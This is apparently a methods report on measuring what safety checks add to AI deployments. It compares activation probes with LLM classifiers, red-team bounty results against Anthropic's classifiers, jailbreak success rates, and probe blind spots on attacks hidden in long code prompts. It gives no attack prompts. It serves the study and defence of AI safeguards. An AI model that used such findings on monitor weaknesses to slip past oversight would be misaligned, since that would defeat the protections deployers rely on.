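Kramár and colleagues used one fixed prompt for the language models, which colleagues of theirs had provided. They tried eight other prompts on short requests, and none produced both fewer false positives and fewer missed attacks than the original, which is decent evidence that the original was reasonable. But the prompts traded one kind of error for the other to different degrees, so choosing among them could have served as a crude way to set a threshold. The researchers chose the probes' threshold to minimize weighted error on validation data, while the language models gave yes-or-no answers with whatever balance of errors the original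 prompt produced.

A fairer comparison would use the prompt with the lowest weighted error on the same validation data. It could also use the language model's probability of answering "harmful", as the Anthropic researchers did, with a threshold set on that probability.

### How the error weights change the winner

The weighted error assigns a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous security breach happened. An earlier version of the paper gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and an appendix still reports those results. The table compares the selected probe design with four baselines under both weightings, using the skill score from the start of this report.

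| Baseline | Baseline's error (missed attacks weigh 5) | Probe's skill | Baseline's error (missed attacks weigh 1) | Probe's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.18% | +0.57 | 1.63% | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | +0.29 | 1.78% | +0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | −0.19 | 0.94% | +0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | −0.29 | 1.32% | +0.33 |

The probe's error is 2.64% when missed attacks have a weight of 5, which is worse than the two larger language models. Its error falls to 0.88% when the weight is 1, which is better than all three language models.

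Part of this reversal comes from the unequal thresholds. The language models made the same mistakes under both weightings because nobody adjusted them, but the probe's threshold could change. When missed attacks had a weight of 1, the probe flagged 0.2% of short ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Without an adjustable threshold, a method can't adapt to the weighting and does well only if its operating point happens to suit it.

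Researchers who change their measure after seeing the results could easily pick one that favours their own method. Here, though, the change eliminated the probe's lead. Kramár and colleagues explain that the old weighting had led to extremely high rates of missed attacks.

The paper's text doesn't match its numbers in a few places. For example, the text says that one variant of the probe "outperforms all LLMs", but the main results table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, worse than Flash and Pro. Under the old weighting, its error was 0.95%, still slightly worse than Pro's 0.94%. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft.

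The printed totals also don't match the nine error rates in the main table. Applying the stated weights to those rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the printed totals must come from different data or weights. Flash has the lower error rate in both the printed and recalculated totals, but the uncertainty is too wide for these small differences to show which method is more accurate.

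Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, Kramár and colleagues also combined it with each language model in a cascade. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, the probe can both clear and flag requests by itself, and it passes on only those that score between two thresholds. The combination with Flash had a lower error than either method alone. Flash had to read about 8% of requests according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. Even at 8%, the cascade would save over 90% of the cost of sending everything to Flash, without the small loss of accuracy from using the probe alone.

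### The test distribution

Two checks can perform equally well on one kind of request and very differently on another. Kramár and colleagues tested checks on short requests for help with cyberattacks and on such requests hidden in very long prompts full of computer code.

| Check | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% |
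| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. If the researchers had tested only short requests, they might have concluded that all six checks were about equally good and recommended the linear probe for its simplicity. That might be right for a chatbot that accepts only short questions, but the linear probe would provide almost no protection for a coding assistant whose users paste in entire projects.

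The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, so its result on long ones shows that its design can handle prompt lengths it wasn't trained on. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive, and the price per request doesn't include that cost.

The Anthropic study shows that data resembling the training set can give the wrong ranking. The classifiers with only a few retrained layers had losses (a measure of prediction error) similar to those of much smaller models on the synthetic training data, but they did far better on unfamiliar data. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped these classifiers generalize. A team that had compared the methods only on examples held back from the training data would have rejected them.

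A fair comparison uses test data that neither the check nor the baseline learned from and that resembles the deployer's own traffic, and it reports results separately for each kind of request. Google took its harmless test cases from the traffic of a different product than the one that supplied the training data. It also chose thresholds on requests unrelated to coding and ran the final test on coding requests. This is stricter than splitting one dataset at random and closer to what happens when a deployer moves a check from one product to another.

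### Attacker effort

Attackers adapt to the defence they face, which makes their effort harder to equalize than data or cost. Suppose checks A and B each have ten weaknesses, two of which they share. Testers find one attack for each of A's weaknesses, then try the same ten attacks on B. A stops none of them and B stops eight, so B looks far safer. If the testers had worked on B instead, A would have stopped eight and B none. Attacks developed against A can reveal only the weaknesses B shares with it, so they don't measure how well B would withstand attackers who targeted B.

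Anthropic's 2025 study did not test its probes or the dedicated classifiers under direct attack, a limitation that Cunningham and colleagues stress. About 2,500 of the harmful test cases came from people who had attacked Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers and who knew nothing about the probes. The comparison was even in that respect, but the researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. They call for direct testing before anyone relies on the results.

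For the 2026 study, Anthropic paid people to attack the new systems directly. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation of classifiers over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the single large classifier that replaced it over 226,000 queries. Per thousand queries, the rates were 0.0187 and 0.0088, an improvement of about a factor of two. Comparing the raw counts would have given a misleading sixfold improvement, because testers sent about three times as many queries to the first system.

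Even this improvement is uncertain. If the two systems had been equally weak, and each query equally likely to expose a weakness, the newer system would have had two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about a quarter of the time. Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an expert may learn more from ten attempts than a beginner from a thousand. The researchers therefore report hours as well. Four attacks on the older system worked on all the target questions, and testers estimated that each took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the newer system took 100 hours.

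Testers made 5 discoveries in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the single classifier. On average, though, testers found the cascade's weaknesses sooner, and the researchers had changed the rewards and the questions between the two tests. No tester in the paid programme found an attack on the cascade that worked on every question, but experts outside it did, after substantial effort and with automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system, which uses probes, had the lowest rate of discoveries of all their systems in over 1,700 hours of testing, and that no attack got detailed answers to all the questions.

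In a fair test, attackers have the same time, tools, rewards and knowledge of each system, and researchers report how success grows with effort. Automated attacks are easier to standardize than human ones, but their results depend on details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with small, reasonable variations in settings such as numerical precision and prompt format. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and fell to 47% without one. Researchers who copy a baseline's result from another paper could therefore see a difference of 14 points between two equally robust defences. Rerunning the baseline with the same code and settings as the new method avoids this problem.

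Small test sets add further noise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Many published tests use 100 prompts or fewer. If the measured success rate on such a test falls from 55% to 45% with a new defence, the defence may not have improved anything.

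## Calculating what a check adds to safeguards already running

Most deployers that consider a new check already have one running. They can replace the existing check or add the new one to it. Each decision needs its own calculation, because a check that would make an excellent replacement may add very little as a second layer.

### Replacing a check or adding one

Suppose a deployer receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 100 are harmful. It runs check A and is considering adding check B. The numbers in this example are invented.

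| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 5,000 |
| B alone | 90 | 5,000 |
| A and B, flagging whatever either one flags | 92 | 8,000 |
| A alone, with a looser threshold | 86 | 8,000 |
| B alone, with a looser threshold | 91 | 8,000 |

The deployer already catches 80 harmful requests with A. Replacing A with B would catch 10 more, with the same number of false flags. B's vendor can truthfully say that B catches 90, but that is the gain for a deployer with no protection.

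Adding B to A gains 6 at an equal number of false flags. The pair catches 92, which is 12 more than A alone, but it also flags 3,000 more harmless requests. A deployer who accepts those extra flags could instead loosen A's threshold and catch 86 without B.

The deployer should also calculate what A adds when B is already running. With a looser threshold, B alone catches 91 requests at the same 8,000 false flags, so keeping A adds one catch a month. If A is expensive, adding so little is a good reason to switch it off.

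### Why two checks overlap

The number of extra harmful requests that a second check catches depends on how it does on the first one's misses:

added detections = share of harmful requests A misses × share of those misses that B catches

A misses 20 of the 100 harmful requests, and B catches 12 of those 20, so B adds detections equal to 20% × 60% = 12% of harmful requests. The 60% cannot be inferred from B's overall detection rate of 90%. If the two checks made independent errors, B would be expected to catch 90% of A's misses, which is 18 requests, and the pair would catch 98. In fact 8 harmful requests get past both checks, four times the 2 expected under independence.

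The full breakdown shows where the missing catches went:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| A misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

B catches 97.5% of the requests that A catches, but only 60% of the ones that A misses. Much of B's detection rate comes from requests that were already covered. If a and b are the two detection rates, the exact relation is:

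added detections = (1 − a) × b − (share caught by both − a × b)

The second bracket is the covariance of the two checks. It is zero when their errors are independent and positive when the checks tend to catch the same requests. Here it is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, which reduces the 18 points to 12.

Two checks that work in completely different ways can still overlap this much if a few requests are very hard for both. Suppose 8 of the 100 harmful requests are so well disguised that neither check catches them, and that the errors on the other 92 are independent. A then catches 80 of the 92 and B catches 90. Together they would catch 91.7 on average, almost exactly the 92 in the example, so the 8 disguised requests are enough to explain the whole shortfall.

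The deployer can't calculate the pair's combined detection rate from the two individual rates alone. If A catches 80% of requests and B catches 90%, the pair could catch anywhere from 90% (if B catches everything A does) to 100% (if B catches everything A misses). Assuming independence can even be too pessimistic. In the BELLS tests, the jailbreak detector LLM Guard caught 80% of jailbreaks but almost no direct requests, so it could add more than independence predicts to a model that refuses direct requests but complies with jailbreaks.

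False flags overlap too, which helps the deployer by reducing the total. A and B flag 5,000 harmless requests each but 8,000 together, so they share 2,000. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 25. Some harmless requests, such as a crime writer's question about poisons, look suspicious enough that almost any check would flag them.

A deployer can measure the added detections directly by running B silently alongside A for a month and having people review only the requests that B flags and A doesn't. In the example, they would read 3,012 requests and find 12 harmful ones, so B would add 12 catches and 3,000 false flags. The deployer doesn't need to know how many harmful requests both checks miss. Reviewers can go through a looser A's extra flags in the same way to find out what it would catch. The work is tedious because only one in 251 of B's extra flags is harmful,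 compared with one in 57 of all its flags.

### Net benefit

Comparing checks at equal false flags avoids the question of how bad a false flag is. The deployer can't avoid it when choosing between B alone, with 90 catches and 5,000 false flags, and the pair, with 92 and 8,000. It needs an exchange rate, w, which is the number of false flags it would accept in return for one more catch. Then:

net benefit = harmful requests caught − harmless requests flagged / w

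The result is measured in catches. The table below applies three exchange rates to the example. It also includes a stricter way to combine the checks, which flags a request only if both checks flag it. This rule catches 78 harmful requests and raises 2,000 false flags.

| Arrangement | w = 100 | w = 1,000 | w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30 | 75 | 79.5 |
| A alone, looser | 6 | 78 | 85.2 |
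| B alone | 40 | 85 | 89.5 |
| B alone, looser | 11 | 83 | 90.2 |
| Flag if either flags | 12 | 84 | 91.2 |
| Flag only if both flag | 58 | 76 | 77.8 |

If one catch is worth 1,000 false flags (w = 1,000), B alone scores 85 and flagging on either check scores 84, so the deployer should switch A off even if it costs nothing to run. Among these six arrangements, requiring agreement is best below w = 250 (by a wide margin at 100), B alone is best between 250 and 1,500, and flagging on either is best above 1,500. A deployer therefore doesn't need to know w precisely. If it is sure that a catch is worth between 300 and 1,200 false flags, it should use B alone.

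The table also shows that the deployer's current version of A is the wrong baseline at w = 1,000, because the looser version is better, 78 against 75. Replacing the current version with B appears to gain 10, but the deployer could have gained 3 of those just by adjusting A's threshold.

The exchange rate between false flags and catches depends on what happens to a flagged request. A false flag does little harm if the user sees a polite refusal and can rephrase the question, but much more if it locks the user's account. Running costs can also be converted into catches. If the deployer would pay $500 for a catch and B costs $2,000 a month more than A, B needs 4 extra catches a month to offset its higher price.

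This method comes from medicine. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it in *Decision curve analysis*, using models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. They start from the threshold probability, the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. Someone who opts for treatment at a risk of 10% is accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the threshold reveals the exchange rate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula as:

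net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold

Sensitivity is the detection rate, prevalence is the base rate, and 1 − specificity is the false positive rate. An exchange rate of 1,000 means odds of 1 to 1,000, so the deployer is willing to flag a request with a one in 1,001 chance of being harmful. For B alone, the formula gives 0.000085 per request, or 85 per million, as in the table.

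A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and includes two trivial predictors for comparison, treating everybody and treating nobody. For the deployer, treating everybody means refusing every request. At w = 10,000, that has a net benefit of about zero, because it catches all 100 harmful requests but also falsely flags 999,900 harmless ones. It would beat the pair only if a catch were worth more than about 124,000 false flags, and a deployer who values catches that highly shouldn't offer the product.

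Exchange rates can also be implicit in other scores. The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues used for the Gemini probes puts ten times as much weight on the false alarm rate as on the missed attack rate. But harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so a single false alarm changes its rate much less than a single missed attack does. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack adds as much to the weighted error as about 1,000 false alarms, and if one in a million is, as much as about 100,000.

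### The uncertainty of a six-point gain

The gain of 6 catches came from comparing the pair with a looser A. Suppose the deployer measured it on a test set with 100 harmful requests. Both arrangements processed the same requests, so only those on which they differed are evidence of which is better. The pair caught 9 that the looser A missed, and the looser A caught 3 that the pair missed. Both caught another 83 and missed the remaining 5.

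If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement and n is the number of harmful requests, then:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error of the gain is √(12 − 0.36) / 100, or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the gain is 6 points, plus or minus 7. The true gain could be 12 points or zero. If the two arrangements were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time.

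With 1,000 harmful requests in the same proportions, the disagreements would rise to 90 and 30 and the margin would shrink to about 2 points, so we could be almost certain the gain was real. But collecting another 900 harmful requests costs money, and is only worth doing if the result could change what the deployer does.

If researchers report only the two totals, 92 and 86, readers have to treat them as results from separate test sets, which gives a margin of error of nearly 9 points on the difference. Researchers can avoid this by also publishing the two disagreement counts, which takes only one line.

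The false flag rate is also uncertain. At a rate of 0.8%, a test with 5,000 harmless requests would produce about 40 false flags, plus or minus 12. Two arrangements that look equal on this test could have true rates of 0.6% and 1%, and that difference might account for part of the apparent gain in catches. Harmless requests are easy to collect, so there is little reason to use a small sample.

### Incremental validity and the argument over medical markers

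Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new test improves a prediction that existing information already allows. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from an interview and is considering a written test. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, so each explains 25% of the variation by itself. If interview and test scores are unrelated, using both explains 50%. But if they have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, using both explains only 31%. The written test then adds 6 percentage points, a quarter of what it explains alone. (These figures are invented too.)

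Medical researchers have the same problem with biomarkers, measurements such as a protein level in the blood. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of studies on heart patients, points out that a marker can be strongly associated with later heart trouble and still add nothing to a model that includes age, diabetes and kidney function. Very few of the studies it covers reported how much their marker added.

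Researchers traditionally measured what a new marker added to established predictors by the change in the area under the ROC curve. They fit one model with the established predictors and another that also included the new marker, then compared the two areas. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) recount in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* that promising markers kept producing disappointingly small changes. Some researchers concluded that the markers were weak, and others that the measure was insensitive.

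In 2008, Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification index (NRI), which counts how many patients the new model moves into a different risk category. In the formula, "events" are people who get the disease:

NRI = (share of events moved up − share moved down) + (share of non-events moved down − share moved up)

By 2013, about 800 papers had used the NRI and cited the original article. Kerr and colleagues show how it can mislead, using data on 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a coronary event. The old model contained race and standard risk factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and the new one added a measure of calcium in the coronary arteries. With a single dividing line at a 10% risk, the NRI was 0.164, the sum of +0.191 for people with events and −0.027 for people without. Since the second group was far larger, the new model misclassified more people than the old one,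 an increase equal to about 2% of everyone in the study, even though the NRI looks like a clear improvement.

Per 1,000 people, the model with the calcium measure correctly moved about 7 more across the 10% risk line and wrongly moved about 26 more. A doctor who treats patients at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the 26 wrong moves cancel only about 3 of the 7 correct ones, which leaves a net benefit of about 4. Counting all errors equally would make the calcium measure look harmful, and would repeat the mistake that made Finley's tornado forecasts look useless.

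With two risk categories, the NRI is the change in the detection rate minus the change in the false positive rate, which is also the change in Peirce's 1884 skill score. In the NRI, one extra detection offsets as many extra false positives as there are non-events per event, regardless of how the doctor or deployer would weigh them. In the heart data, that is about 27 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, three times what the 10% threshold implies. In the example with checks A and B, it would be 9,999 false flags per catch, so choosing by NRI would mean running both checks even when the deployer should use B alone.

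A later version of the index has no categories and counts any movement in predicted risk, however small. Kerr and colleagues describe adding the same marker to four old models, which range from useless (an area under the ROC curve of 0.5) to excellent (0.99). The marker improves the predictions less as the old model gets better, but this version of the NRI is 0.622 every time. A safety team that used it couldn't tell whether a new check had greatly improved a useless system or barely improved an almost perfect one.

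The index can also be positive for a marker that contains no information. Pepe, Fang and colleagues prove in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that this can happen when the new model is miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often the disease occurs. Net benefit and measures derived from the ROC curve don't have this fault. One version of the index, which weights each kind of move by its consequences, is identical to the change in net benefit, which Kerr and colleagues recommend as the best single-number summary of what a marker adds.

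Net benefit can also help choose between two models when other measures can't. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* discusses two models for predicting prostate cancer, with areas under the curve of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the larger area was also somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't decide which one to use from area and calibration alone.

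However, no measure of added value can correct for a weak existing model. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* examined studies that added scan results to a standard heart risk score. It found that the score's performance varied between studies and that this, along with other reporting problems, inflated the apparent value of the scans. A new probe's apparent value is likewise inflated when a team adds it to a badly tuned classifier.

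### Adding a method to the toolbox

A deployer or researcher may also want to know whether a type of method is worth having at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies this for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number stands for a concept people can recognise, such as "mentions of living rooms". A probe could then use these concepts instead of the raw activations, which might help when training data are scarce or unreliable.

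In the study's "quiver of arrows" test, a hypothetical practitioner has five ordinary ways to train a probe, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks whichever does best on validation data, and the researchers record its area under the ROC curve on separate test data. They then add sparse autoencoder probes to the options and repeat the process. The difference between the two results is the value added by access to sparse autoencoder probes.

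Across 113 classification datasets, adding sparse autoencoder probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from did not improve average performance. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked the new probes for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding options can make results worse because validation scores are noisy, so the practitioner sometimes picks a method that scored well by luck. When the training data was cut to as few as two examples or one class was made rare, the practitioner picked the new probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve meaningfully.

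The researchers also tested two conditions in which the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In one they corrupted some training labels, and in the other they changed the style or language of the test texts. For these conditions, they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline could have led them to the opposite conclusion. Their ordinary probes used only the last token of each text, and sparse autoencoder probes limited to the same token beat them on 2.2% of datasets. When the sparse autoencoder probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%. When the researchers gave the ordinary probes every token too, the figure dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from using more of the text.

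The researchers used test results to decide which sparse autoencoders to include, which leaked a little information in the autoencoders' favour. They also added several sparse autoencoder probes at once, which hurt the autoencoders by making validation more likely to select a probe that had scored well by chance. Neither effect looks large enough to hide a substantial benefit. Most of the datasets are unrelated to safety, with subjects such as news topics and the sports that athletes play. Only a few cover subjects such as toxic or hateful language.

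The test also measures a probe's value as a replacement for other probes rather than as an addition to them, because the practitioner ends up with one probe per task. In the earlier example, the practitioner would pick check B and never discover that A and B together catch 92. A sparse autoencoder probe that was worse overall but caught different cases would therefore score zero. To detect this value, the researchers would have had to combine the probes' scores and compare the result with a combination of the same number of ordinary probes.

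Sparse autoencoders did help Kantamneni and colleagues discover flaws in their data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the most informative features responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts turned out to be more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression and count this as a tie. That may undervalue the autoencoders a little, since by then they knew what to look for.

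### The model's own refusals

The guarded model's training to refuse is one of the safeguards already running, so it limits how much a check on prompts can add. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026) reports that at least 93% of responses to malicious prompts were safe, and we can use that figure to roughly calculate the limit.

The study sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and 3,178 of those prompts were labeled malicious. A perfect prompt filter would block all 3,178 and nothing else, so its detection rate would be 100% when scored on prompt labels against a baseline of no protection. But Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful responses to only about 1.5% of all the prompts, so the filter could prevent at most about 90 harmful responses on that model. On Gemma 3 27B, where the rate was 6.2%, it could prevent about 370, so it could add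 about four times as much protection to Gemma as to Qwen.

The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. A deployer therefore can't rely on a test of someone else's model to measure what a filter adds, and has to run the filter on prompts that its own model answers harmfully.

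The 93% figure probably overstates how much protection refusals provide. Only 520 of the malicious prompts are plain harmful instructions. The rest come from collections of prompt injections, and a model can follow many of those without producing anything dangerous. The study also used single prompts, whereas a determined attacker who gets a refusal will rephrase and try again. However, some of the filter's unnecessary blocks do the user little harm, because the model would have refused those requests anyway.

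The researchers also tested what a check gains from reading the response along with the prompt. After retraining on the study's data, four of the five classifiers had a precision of 46% to 49% with the prompt alone, so more than half of what they blocked was safe. With the response, precision rose to between 58% and 64%. This probably overstates what the response adds, because the researchers trained each classifier on prompts and responses together and then hid the responses for the prompt-only test. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better. In the medical studies, by contrast, researchers fit the old model separately, so it can perform as well as its own inputs allow.

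### What classifiers add to refusals

Refusals do much worse against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type and reports how much the classifiers add. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

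Participants in a bounty programme had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with these classifiers. The researchers took a random 10% of the attack prompts and replayed them with different safeguards switched on:

| Safeguards running | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks stopped by the newest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | |
| Refusal training | 14% | 1 in 8 |
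| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 6 in 7 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3 in 4 |

The last column is the conditional detection rate from the example with A and B. It suggests that the classifiers caught most of what the refusals missed, but several features of the test affect the numbers.

All the prompts came from people attacking a model that already had refusal training. They had no reason to submit requests it would obviously refuse, so the test understates how well refusals work against ordinary harmful requests. Many had also watered down their questions to avoid the safeguards, which is probably why only 16% of the prompts extracted much harmful detail even from a model with no protection.

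Each check's measured contribution also depends on the order in which the checks are added. The output classifier is credited with only 1.5 percentage points because it was added last. If the researchers had added it before the input classifier, it might have been credited with most of the improvement.

False positives are the biggest problem. This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which is too much for any company to run it. Refusing 44% of requests at random would have cut the attacks' success rate from 14% to about 8%, so the classifiers clearly did much better than chance. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and let even fewer of these attacks through, but nobody had attacked that version directly, so the comparison may make it look better than it is.

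In their main test of a usable system, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They generated jailbreaks automatically and kept only those that worked on a model without safety training. Of the held-out attempts, 86% succeeded against the model's refusals alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attacks that the refusals missed. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

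The researchers didn't test a model trained to refuse 0.38 percentage points more often, which they would have needed to compare this at equal false flags. Training such a model would be the equivalent of loosening check A. Slightly stricter refusals seem unlikely to close the 81-point gap against jailbreaks, but they might do almost as well as classifiers against plain requests.

Sharma and colleagues also compared their system with another realistic option, keeping the refusals and adding a prompted classifier. They tested three versions of that classifier, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which saw 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of them, increased refusals the least and cost less to run. This comparison is stronger evidence for using the trained classifiers than the drop from 86% to 5%, because a deployer worried about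 chemical weapons wouldn't have relied on refusals alone.

The margins of error on these results are probably too narrow. The held-out test has 5,681 attempts, but all of them target the same ten questions. In the bounty programme, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. If success depends that much on the question, the results are a less reliable guide to new questions than the sample size suggests. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole questions rather than single attempts when they calculate the margin of error.

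### Combining a probe with a classifier

The successor study from 2026 shows how to measure what a check adds while holding false flags equal. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of checks by averaging their scores, then set the threshold so that each combination refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. Checks used alone had the same limit, so no combination could outperform a single check just by flagging more.

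In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a small classifier and a probe together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding an even smaller classifier instead of the probe helped only a little, even though it takes more compute than the probe, which needs almost none.

This is probably because the two classifiers overlap more in what they detect. They ranked the attacks in a more similar order than the probe and the small classifier did, which suggests that the probe picks up different signals. This evidence is indirect because the correlation covers all attacks, including the many easy ones. The share of the classifier's misses that the probe catches would have been more informative, and the researchers could have calculated it from the same data. They also chose the weights for each average on the test set, but that probably made little difference, because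 equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

Refusal rates that are equal on WildChat may differ on other traffic. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did, so a deployer with many chemists among its users would see more harmless questions refused in exchange for the added protection than the WildChat test indicates.

Measuring refusals on real traffic also changes the comparison between complete systems. The final system, which combines a probe and a classifier, refused 0.050% of production traffic, about 40% more than the 0.036% refused by the two-stage system without a probe. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the final system at a lower rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally weak, so few discoveries in the final one would still happen about half the time. The main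 reason to use the probe in production is that it needs much less computation.

The paper's introduction compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, a reduction of more than 85%. But Anthropic's newer implementation of that earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so a deployer already running it would reduce refusals by about a third by switching to the final system.

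## Evaluations and audits: what would be known without them

An evaluation or audit can only help by informing someone's decision about a model, such as whether to release it, delay it or train it again. Its added value is therefore how much better that decision is than the one the deployer would have made with the information it already had. For a new model, most deployers already have its general capability scores, the safety results of earlier models, the results of cheaper tests, and complaints from staff or early customers who use it every day.

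### Putting a value on a test

Economists call this improvement the value of information. Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A delay to find and fix the flaw costs 1 unit, whether or not the model has one. Releasing a flawed model costs 20 units, and releasing a sound one costs nothing. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a delay always solves the problem.)

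Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10% × 20, or 2 units, so the developer should delay and lose 1 unit. The developer could instead run one of two tests and delay only if the test flags the model.

| | No test | Cheap test | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models caught | | 70% | 90% |
| Sound models flagged | | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a delay | 100% | 16% | 18% |
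| Chance of releasing a flawed model | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected loss from delay | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Expected loss from a flawed release | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Total expected loss | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The better test is worth 0.62 units to a developer with no test, but only 0.38 to one that already runs the cheap test. Each developer should pay no more than that amount for it. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.9 units, because the developer would still bear the cost of a delay whenever the model was flawed.

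The developer could also run both tests and delay if either one flags the model. If the tests' errors are independent, the expected loss falls to 0.33, so keeping the cheap test alongside the better one reduces the expected loss by 0.05 units. The reduction is smaller if the tests tend to miss the same problems.

All the value in this example comes from releasing sound models sooner. A developer that always delays never releases a flawed model. One that relies on the better test releases a flawed model 1% of the time, but accepts that risk because it avoids more than four out of five delays.

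### Results that can't change the decision

The developer should release the model whenever the chance of a flaw is below 5%, since at 5% the expected loss from release (5% × 20) equals the loss from a delay. A clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 3.6% with the cheap test and to 1.2% with the better one, so either result changes the decision from delay to release. If a test caught only half of flawed models, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance only to 5.8%. The developer should then delay whatever the result, so the test would provide evidence but not improve the decision. Acting on its results would give an expected loss of 1.14, compared with 1 for delaying without a test.

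What the developer knew beforehand matters just as much. The table keeps the two original tests and changes only the chance of a flaw.

| Chance of a flaw before testing | Best decision without a test | Value of cheap test | Value of better test | Gain from better over cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5% | Either | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
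| 10% | Delay | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 30% | Delay | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both tests are worth most when the chance of a flaw before testing is 5%, the point at which the developer has no reason to prefer either decision. For a small update to a model with a long clean record, the chance might be 0.1%. A flag from the better test would then raise it to only 0.9%. The developer should still release the model, so the test isn't worth paying for.

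A company's decision may be fixed for organizational reasons, such as a launch date that marketing has already announced, or because nobody who sees the results has the authority to delay. The deployer can check for this by writing down, before the test, what it would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, the test can't improve that decision.

An evaluation that doesn't change the decision to release a model may still improve another decision. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes tests for Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds for dangerous abilities in Google's safety framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them, so the tests gave no reason to hold it back. But it was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at helping with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding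 up its work on safeguards. To measure how much the evaluation added, we would have to know whether Google would have done the same based on the model's general coding scores alone.

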